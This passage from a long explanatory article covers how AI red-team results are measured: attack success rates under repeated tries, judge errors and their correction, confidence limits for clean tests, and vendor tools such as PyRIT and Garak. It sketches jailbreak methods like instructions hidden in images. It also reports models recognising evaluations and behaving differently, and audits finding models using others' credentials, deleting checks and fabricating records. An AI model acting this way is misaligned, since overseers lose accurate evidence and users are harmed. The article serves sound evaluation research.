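Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the settings mattered by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every combination of settings. On the 13B model, the single-try success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is), but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from practically no chance to a small one, and 49 tries can turn a small chance into a likely success.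 On the smaller 7B model, the single-try rate rose more noticeably with temperature, so the settings had some effect there apart from the repeated tries.

Repeating a plain request may work almost as well as using an elaborate attack. A 2024 study by Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, each given about 50 tries per goal, with a baseline of sending the plain request once. For Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study, the baseline success rate was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, at least one response succeeded for 83% of them.

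The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many of the jailbreaks added little beyond what repeating a plain request achieves. A new attack that is allowed 50 attempts should have to do better than 50 plain requests.

The Llama 2 models date from 2023, so these results don't show how often repeated requests succeed against current models. The lesson about counting applies to models of any age.

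#### Why an average rate can't be converted

Putting a published single-try rate into the formula does not give the rate for 50 tries, because p applies to a single goal and differs from one goal to another.

Imagine two chatbots that each have a single-try attack success rate of 20%. The first has a 20% chance of failing on each try, whatever the attacker's goal, so after 50 tries per goal it will have failed on practically all of them. The second always fails on the same 20 goals out of 100 and never on the other 80, so its rate is still 20% after 50 tries. Readers can't tell these two systems apart from a report that gives only the single-try average, although the first is far more exposed to a persistent attacker.

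Real systems fall somewhere in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that the chance of every attempt at a given goal failing drops exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over many goals, though, the failure rate drops more slowly, following a power law, because a few goals are much harder to achieve than the rest.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) turns this into a formula by assuming that the chances of success across goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. After a large number of tries N, the success rate is approximately:

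1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials. The factor N^(−α) determines how quickly the unbroken share of goals shrinks. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of tries halves that share. A smaller α means that more goals have almost no chance of success, so extra tries achieve less. Testers could use the formula to project results from a small experiment to a larger number of tries, but the projection is only as accurate as the assumed curve. Recording the number of successes and tries for each goal lets others check it.

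#### Other ways to combine tries

*The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter rule than the usual one, counting a goal as achieved only if all k tries succeed, rather than at least one. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of achieving a goal under the strict rule is p^k, which falls as k grows. With p = 0.9 and ten tries, the usual rule gives a rate of practically 100%, while the strict rule gives 35%. The strict rule is useful for judging whether an attack works reliably, but a retailer that would lose money on the first fraudulent refund needs the usual one.

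Teams also differ in whether they allow a different attack for each goal. Suppose a team has ten attack templates, each of which works on a different 10 of 100 goals. The best single template has a success rate of 10%, but the ten together have a rate of 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers have used "Top‑1" for both calculations, so readers can't tell from the label alone which one a team used. They also found that papers often defined their rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the accompanying code.

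### Whether the goals represent real harm

If a list of harmful questions includes harmless ones, a model that answers them may raise the attack success rate, even though answering them is not a safety failure. Chu and colleagues tested models with 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, ten in each of 16 categories. Even without a jailbreak, the models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and with 80% to 94% in some categories.

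Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some of those rates were high because they counted answers that no reasonable reading of the companies' policies would forbid. The adult content category, for example, included requests for tips on using dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers.

They then checked all ten requests in the political category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time of the original study. Complying with one would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were not violations. Many asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, but gave no details about the campaign. A model that replies "yes, what is your campaign about?" has not yet produced any forbidden material.

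Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 0.80 for this category on two OpenAI models, and presented it as a failure to enforce the company's ban on political activities. The data can't support that conclusion, because only one of the ten requests clearly violated the ban. In the example outputs that Chu and colleagues released, another model, Llama 3, refused that request and answered or asked for details about the others.

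Some of the borderline verdicts are debatable. OpenAI's policy also prohibited "facilitating" certain political activities, which could cover general advice on how to run a campaign, so a strict reader would count more violations than the Microsoft team did. This disagreement is a reason to settle the success criteria before calculating a rate.

Poorly chosen goals also distort comparisons between types of harm. If a test includes easy requests about adult content and difficult ones about hate speech, a higher success rate for adult content may reflect only that difference in difficulty. Comparing categories makes more sense if the requests are a representative sample of real use, because the rates then describe how often each type of failure occurs in practice.

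*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates why goals and attacks that succeed on almost every system are weak evidence that a particular system is unsafe. Suppose 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones fail a test. An unsafe system is then nine times as likely to fail as a safe one. If 85% of the safe systems fail instead, the ratio drops to about 1.06, and a failure is almost worthless as evidence. The attack success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in both cases. Kaur's percentages are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones for most tests, but a question about dating apps is probably uninformative.

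Kaur accepts Chouldechova and colleagues' criticism but argues against concluding that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, because they can support some specific claims. Whether they do depends on how common the failure is and how many independent tries the testers make. These two factors matter most when a test finds no failures.

### Judges and their errors

A judge can miss a real success or count a harmless response as one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other responses it wrongly counts as successes.

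Let a be the true success rate with one response per goal. The judge catches a share of the real successes, which contributes TPR × a to the observed rate. It also wrongly counts some of the remaining responses, which contributes FPR × (1 − a). On average, the observed rate is therefore:

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. In their example, half of the attacks on each system really succeed, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. The table applies the example to 1,000 responses per system.

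| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| Real successes that the judge catches | 380 (TPR 0.76) | 450 (TPR 0.90) |
| Other responses that it wrongly counts | 80 (FPR 0.16) | 150 (FPR 0.30) |
| Observed success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |

System B looks much worse only because of the judge's errors. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate on both systems would not reveal the problem, because accuracy combines the two kinds of mistake. A larger sample would not help either, since it would only increase confidence in a false difference.

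Something similar has happened with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 jailbreaking paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed that both judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

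The attack can affect the judge too. Some jailbreaks add nonsense strings that may cause the target to produce a reply that looks compliant but contains nothing useful. If the judge counts such replies as successes, the attack will seem more effective than it is.

#### How bad are current judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint from March 2026, ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 responses that one AI judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of these responses harmful, or 22% (the text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses). The study also tested four other AI judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, they did only slightly better than chance.

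This doesn't mean that judges are right only half the time in ordinary use, because every response in the sample had already triggered one judge. That excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. The sample also doesn't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed. The study is strong evidence of how judges perform on responses that look harmful, which are the ones that determine a success rate.

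Even a judge with a low false positive rate can inflate the measured attack success rate when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The measured rate will be about 5.9%, and roughly 85% of the attacks counted as successes will actually have failed.

Repeated tries make this worse, because the judge can make a mistake on each one. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) audited one AI judge on the 20 goals that were hardest to achieve and found that almost all the successes it had counted were false. These false successes made up about 1.4% of the responses to those goals. If each response had an independent 1.4% chance of being wrongly counted as a success, a goal that nobody had achieved would have a 51% chance of counting as achieved after 50 tries and a 99.6% chance after 392. Real errors may cluster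 on certain goals, which would make the chance grow more slowly.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* observed the effect in an attack called Best‑of‑N, with up to 10,000 tries per goal. In one comparison, Best‑of‑N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. That adjustment is rough because it ignores the successes that judges miss. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is actually harmful.

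Other evidence is mixed. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that develop over several messages, found that two recently released judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same two models. By contrast, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared an AI judge with human reviewers on 300 responses and got similar totals, with the judge marking 150 as unsafe and the humans 136.

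Totals can be similar even when many individual verdicts differ, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The judge could have reached 150 by wrongly marking 14 safe responses as unsafe and making no other errors, or by missing 50 unsafe responses and wrongly marking 64 safe ones. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the verdicts response by response.

Adding more judges does not reliably solve the problem either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found goals on which nearly all of its judges agreed and were consistently wrong. A team also cannot assume that an AI judge will follow the written criteria it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave judges different definitions of safety and found that they mostly kept to their own. For instance, a retailer could tell a judge that discussing competitors' prices is forbidden and still get verdicts based on a general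 idea of harmful content.

Human labels also need criteria. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model showed an intention to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. That is a sensible way to test whether a model refuses, but it would overstate the danger if used to measure whether criminals could use the answer.

### Correcting a rate for judge errors

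If testers know the judge's TPR and FPR, they can rearrange the earlier formula to recover the true rate:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50 for System B, which removes the false difference between them.

The method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and epidemiologists have used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. Testers estimate the judge's two error rates by comparing its classifications with human labels on a sample of responses.

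One of Lee and colleagues' examples uses the same TPR and FPR as System B. With those values, the judge overstates any true success rate below 75% and understates any above it. The overstatement is greatest for the safest systems. If no attack succeeded, the measured rate would still be 30%.

The correction fails if the TPR and FPR are equal, because the judge's verdict then has no connection with the truth and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, a small error in either one produces a large error in the result. The formula can also return a negative success rate when the observed rate is below the estimated FPR. It applies to single responses, so a team can't use it on a best-of-50 rate without measuring the judge's errors on the final verdict for each goal. Alternatively, the team can have people check the apparent successes and a sample of the apparent failures.

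A judge's error rates measured on one system can be wrong for another. Lee and colleagues show that the labelled sample used to measure those rates can contain a different mix of successes and failures from the main test, provided the judge's chance of error depends only on whether a response is really a success. Reusing the rates for another system is safe under that assumption, but it fails whenever one system's style is harder to judge accurately than another's.

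Applying System B's error rates to System A gives a corrected rate of (0.46 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 27%. System B's corrected rate is still 50%, so the correction has widened the gap between two equally vulnerable systems from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested how often this matters, using exam questions instead of attacks. He had two AI judges mark two models' biology answers. For one judge, TPR minus FPR was 0.53 on the first model's answers and 0.18 on the second's. In one comparison, assuming the same judge error rates for both models gave a confident but wrong result, in which the better model appeared worse. Methods that used human labels from both models were generally more stable in his simulations, although they cost more.

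Fiedler recommends reporting TPR minus FPR for each system and checking whether it differs between them. A difference is a useful warning sign, but, as he acknowledges, a match isn't enough to justify using the same error rates for both systems. TPR minus FPR is 0.60 for both System A and System B, yet using the same error rates for both would still produce the false gap of 23 points. Testers therefore need to compare the TPR and the FPR separately.

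All this depends on human labels. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published guidance on automated evaluation. *Best Practice* recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It excludes red teaming, but an AI judge needs the same check there. For a comparison, the sample should include responses from every system and every attack, and both responses the judge passed and those it flagged.

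### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, a different set of 100 goals would have produced a slightly different rate. For 30 successes out of 100, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100), or about 9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 21% to 39%. If attacks on a second chatbot succeed for 40 of another 100 goals, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −3 to 23 points, so the retailer can't be confident that the second chatbot is worse.

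Running each goal 50 times produces 5,000 results, and treating them all as independent would wrongly shrink the 9-point margin to about 1 point. If some goals always succeed and the others always fail, the extra 4,900 runs add no information about goals outside the test. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a paper on security tests for AI agents, argues more generally that repeated observations are not independent evidence just because software can reproduce them. Repetition improves the estimate for each goal, but testers need more goals to learn about a wider range of frauds.

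The judge adds uncertainty of its own, because testers have only an estimate of its error rates. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of error. If r is the observed rate over n responses, and people have labelled m₁ real successes and m₀ other responses to check the judge, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately:

√[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)

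Suppose the judge counts 300 successes in 500 responses from System B. Ignoring the judge's errors gives an interval from 56% to 64%, which excludes the true rate of 50%. If people have labelled 100 real successes and 100 other responses to check the judge, the corrected interval runs from about 39% to 61%, which includes the true rate. Extra test responses would narrow this interval only slightly, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample.

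These intervals assume that the goals are a random sample from the population of interest. Red teams often write their goals by hand or take them from an existing list, and a margin of error doesn't measure how far those goals differ from what real attackers want. For that reason, Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about validity than about sampling error.

### What must accompany a reported rate

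A team that only wants examples of failures can skip most of this, but anyone who publishes an attack success rate for comparison has to include the information readers need to interpret it.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define what they are measuring, choose comparable estimands, check that the goals meet the success criteria, and report the judge's performance separately for each system and attack. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that evaluators should report uncertainty, document how they combine repeated trials, and keep full logs of the tested model and the judge. Detailed logs are especially valuable because they may let others recalculate a rate with a different attempt budget or judge, and without them an unfair comparison often cannot be corrected.

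The table sets out a minimum, with an invented result for the retailer's chatbot.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| System and settings | The September release, with its usual instructions, abuse filter and refund cap switched on |
| Success criteria | The payment function issues a refund that the order record does not justify |
| Goals | 100 attempted frauds, drawn at random from last year's fraud reports |
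| Conditions of attack | Testers use the public chat, have no inside information and may change their approach after each refusal |
| Attempt budget and counting rule | Up to ten tries per goal, with one success enough; 8 goals achieved on the first try and 30 within ten |
| Judge and its errors | Software checks the payment log; staff confirmed all 30 successes and found no missed refunds among the 70 failures |
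| Result and uncertainty | 30% of goals within ten tries, with a 95% interval from 21% to 39% |

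## What a test that finds nothing shows

Suppose a red team tries 300 times to get an unjustified refund out of a retailer's chatbot, and every attempt fails. To conclude that the chatbot is safe, the retailer has to assume that the true success rate is acceptably low, that criminals will attack the way the testers did, that the testers tried everything that matters, and that the chatbot treats customers the same way it treats testers. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the testers did their work perfectly.

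### The statistical best case

With a success rate of p per attempt, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, as before. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When a test finds nothing, statisticians estimate the upper limit on the true rate by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. This is called the rule of three, and it uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 clean attempts, the upper limit is 1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1% or more, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing.

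The true rate could be zero, but it could also be 1 in 1,000. A chatbot with that failure rate would pass the 300-attempt test 74% of the time. If criminals then made 50,000 attempts in a year, the retailer would pay about 50 fraudulent refunds.

Kaur works at a security vendor's research lab, but readers can check the arithmetic. A run with no failures on AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful prompts, gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. The table shows how often a system with a given failure rate would pass tests of different sizes by luck.

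| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a system doesn't fail on any of 520 prompts, that is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. How much evidence is enough depends on the harm. Kaur imagines a regulator who initially thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. To distinguish a system that fails 1 time in 100 from one that fails half as often, this regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure. To distinguish a system that fails 1 time in 10,000 from one that fails half as often, the regulator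 needs 92,097.

### Where the assumptions fail

Red teams often write a few attacks and reword each one several times. Like repeated runs of one goal, these versions are not independent trials. If 300 prompts are 30 attacks in ten versions each, and all the versions of an attack always succeed or fail together, the team has run only 30 trials and the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 10%.

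For milder cases, survey statisticians divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones and the limit rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly if it is substantial.

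The rule of three also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge misses half of the real successes, the limit doubles to 2%.

The hardest assumption to check is that the test attacks are a random sample of the attacks the system will face. The retailer's 300 attempts through the chat window put no upper limit on the success rate of attacks hidden in complaint attachments. Every attachment attack could work while the chat tests found nothing, even after another 3,000 attempts.

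Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another popular set of prompts, with 9,089 queries from real users. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

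### Attackers who adapt

Even a random sample of past attacks would not give the retailer a limit on what a determined criminal can do. Suppose one wording in 10,000 produces a refund. A team that tries 300 random wordings has a 97% chance of missing it. But a criminal can start with a wording the chatbot refuses, notice which changes bring it closer to agreeing, and make more changes like those. Once the criminal finds a wording that works, they can use it successfully on every order, even though the success rate for random wordings is still 1 in 10,000.

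The same problem affects claims about safeguards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from several laboratories, overturned most of the strong results that designers had reported for their published defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that this has happened repeatedly in machine learning, and so counts only results from attackers who know which defence they face. It presents its findings as the outcome of a harder test, not as a correction of the original papers. A designer can honestly report that a defence withstood the attacks known at the time without knowing how it will perform against someone who studies it.

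The obvious remedy is adaptive testing, in which testers adjust each attempt to the last response. But according to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different tester or a new random seed, and no shared notes. After three trials that find nothing, the chance that another would succeed could still be as high as 63%.

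One good campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur's hypothetical team from the previous section breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones, so it is nine times as likely to find nothing if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence, assuming that an unsafe system fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on 1 in 2,000.

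It is hard to know whether the team breaks 90% of unsafe systems. To check, the retailer could plant a flaw in a copy of its chatbot and see how often testers find it, which scientists call a positive control. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build models suitable for this but almost never report how often their testing procedures succeed against them. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a test found nothing because the system is strong or because the red team is weak.

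### Coverage

Coverage is the share of items on a list that the tests have tried, so readers can't interpret a coverage figure without knowing what the list contains. The list might contain the chatbot's functions, 20 kinds of fraud, or the headings of a published classification of risks. A team could cover every heading in English without testing any other language.

Ordinary software has a fixed number of lines of code, so testers can at least calculate how many of them a test has run. Nobody can list every message or file a customer might send to an AI model. A team could finish a list of known attack techniques, but the list would leave out techniques nobody has invented yet. "Complete coverage" therefore has no meaning unless the team first defines which attacks it is trying to cover. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) quotes OpenAI as wanting to know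 how models behave in "far more situations than we can ever test".

The number of attempts also matters, because a team can call an item covered after one attempt or after 1,000. Suppose the retailer lists 20 frauds, 15 attack techniques, five languages and three places where an attacker can insert text, which makes 4,500 combinations. One attempt at each would cover the whole list, but putting an upper limit of 1% on each combination's success rate would take 300 attempts at each without a single success, or 1.35 million in total.

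A test's depth also depends on how long its conversations are. Anthropic argued in a paper published on November 13 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is also misleading if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The study did not establish whether models consider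 if they are being tested without being asked, or whether they behave differently when they recognise a test.

Models often recognize that they are being tested without mentioning it. In testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases.

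The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). Peralice calls the findings very tentative, and chose that line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work.

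In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether agents heed warnings, and all six models did worse in it, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

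The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. A model that expects a trick presumably mistakes a genuine warning for one. In a separate experiment, telling agents only that they were being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

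*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work in which the effect of evaluation awareness varied in size and direction between models, including a study of open-weight models that found small effects at most. A test that finds nothing could therefore make a system look safer or less safe than it is. More attempts won't show which, because they all contain the same signs of a test, such as an order database in which every customer is called Test User.

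*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. But Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit research group, said that test results are among the industry's best evidence about safety, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

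### The "security theater" charge

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red teaming is security theater, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, including tests of GPT‑4 and the 2023 event at DEF CON, surveyed 104 research papers, and read public comments sent to NIST.

A study of six red-teaming exercises found, as CSET did, no agreement on how red teaming should be done. Crowdsourced testers, who typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, concentrated on risks where failures were easy to produce, so harder risks may have gone completely untested. Specific examples were published for only half of the exercises. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and developers often said so little about their repairs that outsiders couldn't tell whether the problems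 had been fixed.

Feffer and colleagues say that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theater, but they still call existing tests "necessary but perhaps insufficient". *Security practices in AI development* (2025) is harsher. It argues that because red teams can adjust their threat models so freely, companies can invoke red teaming whenever people worry about AI, to show that they are already doing something.

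The best defence of red-teaming is that finding and fixing one failure is useful even if others remain. If a red team discovers that an attachment to a complaint can trigger a refund, the retailer can close that route by stopping its chatbot from acting on attachments. Feffer and colleagues' own evidence supports this, since every exercise they studied found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about the practice and responds with case studies of attacks on whole products.

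OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes a recent version of the same idea, called adversarial auditing, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. AI agents with a lot of computing power search for failures. Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that got in their way and fabricating records without telling the user. Such audits give developers failures to fix, but they don't show how often those failures happen in real use.

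This reply applies only when a red team finds problems. A company that advertises a clean report can't use it as a defense, because the red team gave the company nothing to fix.

### Clean results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long relied on safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cautions that safety cases about AI alignment differ significantly from established practice.

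In a safety case, a clean red-team result can support one narrow claim while other evidence supports the rest. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, is assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the four claims Apollo will examine. One is that strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion. The others are that training did not reward it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If a model passed the red-team tests only because it recognised them, evidence on the other claims might still expose the problem.

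*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) offers a template that sets maximum failure rates and lists "defeaters", facts that would undermine the argument. For the retailer, one defeater would be a log showing that the chatbot had identified the fake database. The template also requires new tests after any change to the model, its prompt, its resources or its rules. Otherwise, a retailer that updates its chatbot in December would be relying on evidence about September's version.

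Kaur wants safety cases to report, for every test that finds no failures, the number of trials, what counted as a trial, and the testers' success rate against a positive control. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Kaur recommends that developers say when a harm is so rare that no practical number of failure-free prompts could rule it out, and name the other evidence they rely on.

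## What vendor frameworks contain

A retailer that wants to red-team its chatbot will probably start with something a vendor has published. Some developers describe how they test their own systems, as Microsoft's red team does in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Some release open-source tools, such as Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak. Other companies sell a testing platform and publish a guide alongside it, as the training-data supplier Scale AI did in 2023. Consultancies sell their testers' time and describe the method the testers follow.

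Outsiders can check an open-source tool by reading its code and repeating the same test, but they mostly have to trust a developer or consultancy that describes its own work. A product can also belong to more than one kind. Promptfoo began as an open-source tool in 2024 and later also became a commercial platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). OWASP publishes criteria that buyers can use to assess vendors of both services and tools.

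Most frameworks combine several of the parts below.

| Part | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification | Sorts possible failures under headings | OpenAI's areas of testing include cybersecurity, natural sciences and bias |
| Attack library | Supplies ready-made ways of attacking | PyRIT includes published attacks that build up over many messages |
| Scoring scheme | Turns each response into a verdict or number | PyRIT can return true or false, a grade or a category |
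| Mapping | Links the tests to an outside document | Garak can group its results under OWASP's top ten risks for LLMs |
| Process diagram | Shows the order of the work | Microsoft's diagram of PyRIT shows an attacking model and a target exchanging messages |
| Recommended purchase | Points the reader to a product | Scale AI announced its testing product together with its guide |

Four frameworks show how much these parts vary. Useful points of comparison are the threat model, the testing method, who judges the results, the resulting score, and what the vendor discloses and sells.

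### Microsoft's red team and PyRIT

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. It describes each attack by the system, the "actor" the testers imitate, the steps they take, the weakness they exploit and the impact. The actor can be a scammer or a grieving person who asks a chatbot for advice, so the scheme also covers failures without an attacker.

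The team recommends starting from the impact and working backwards. The retailer would start with the money lost to a false refund, rather than a list of jailbreaks, and then list the ways someone could cause that loss. The team also considers what the model can do. For example, a small model may not understand a request in an unusual encoding, so testing it with encoded attacks would waste time.

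Many of the attacks in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* are simple. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when testers put the instructions on a picture. Another attack didn't target a model, so testing the model alone would have missed it. A malicious video file could exploit an outdated software component in a video-processing product to reach the company's internal systems.

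People do much of the judging. The team finds that AI judges are good enough for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where it has called in experts. To check an image generator for gender bias, testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

The paper discloses little about how often anything failed. It prints four of the pictures from the bias test but no totals, and it uses "usually" and "often" when describing the image attack without giving rates. It is a good source of ideas about what to test, but readers can't use it to judge how safe any Microsoft product is.

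The team wrote the PyRIT software for its own operations. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) divides the software into six components. To test the retailer's chatbot, a tester would connect it as the target, choose a dataset of prompts, and add converters that translate each prompt or turn it into an image or audio. A scorer judges the responses, an orchestrator runs the exchange, and a memory component records every message before and after conversion.

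Because the tester chooses these components, the tester supplies most of the threat model. The scorer can be a fixed rule, a conventional classifier or an AI model, so a success rate measured with PyRIT means little unless the scorer is known. In one demonstration, PyRIT extracted the passwords from the first four of ten levels of Gandalf, a chatbot that the security company Lakera built for people to practise on. Success was much easier to judge than in most tests because a password is easy to check.

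Microsoft releases PyRIT for free under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and alter the code. The tool works with other companies' models, although it also has built-in support for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft sells the copilots that its red team tests, so it has an interest in readers believing that the testing is thorough. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report that PyRIT was used in more than 100 operations, but the total in the other paper is just over 80 operations as of the same month. One of these figures may be a count of products instead.

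### NVIDIA's Garak

Garak leaves far fewer decisions to the user. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a program that finds the computers and services on a network by sending them data and analysing the replies. Garak's "probes" send prompts to a model, sometimes thousands in a run, and its "detectors" examine the responses. Optional "buffs" change the prompts before they reach the model, for instance by paraphrasing them.

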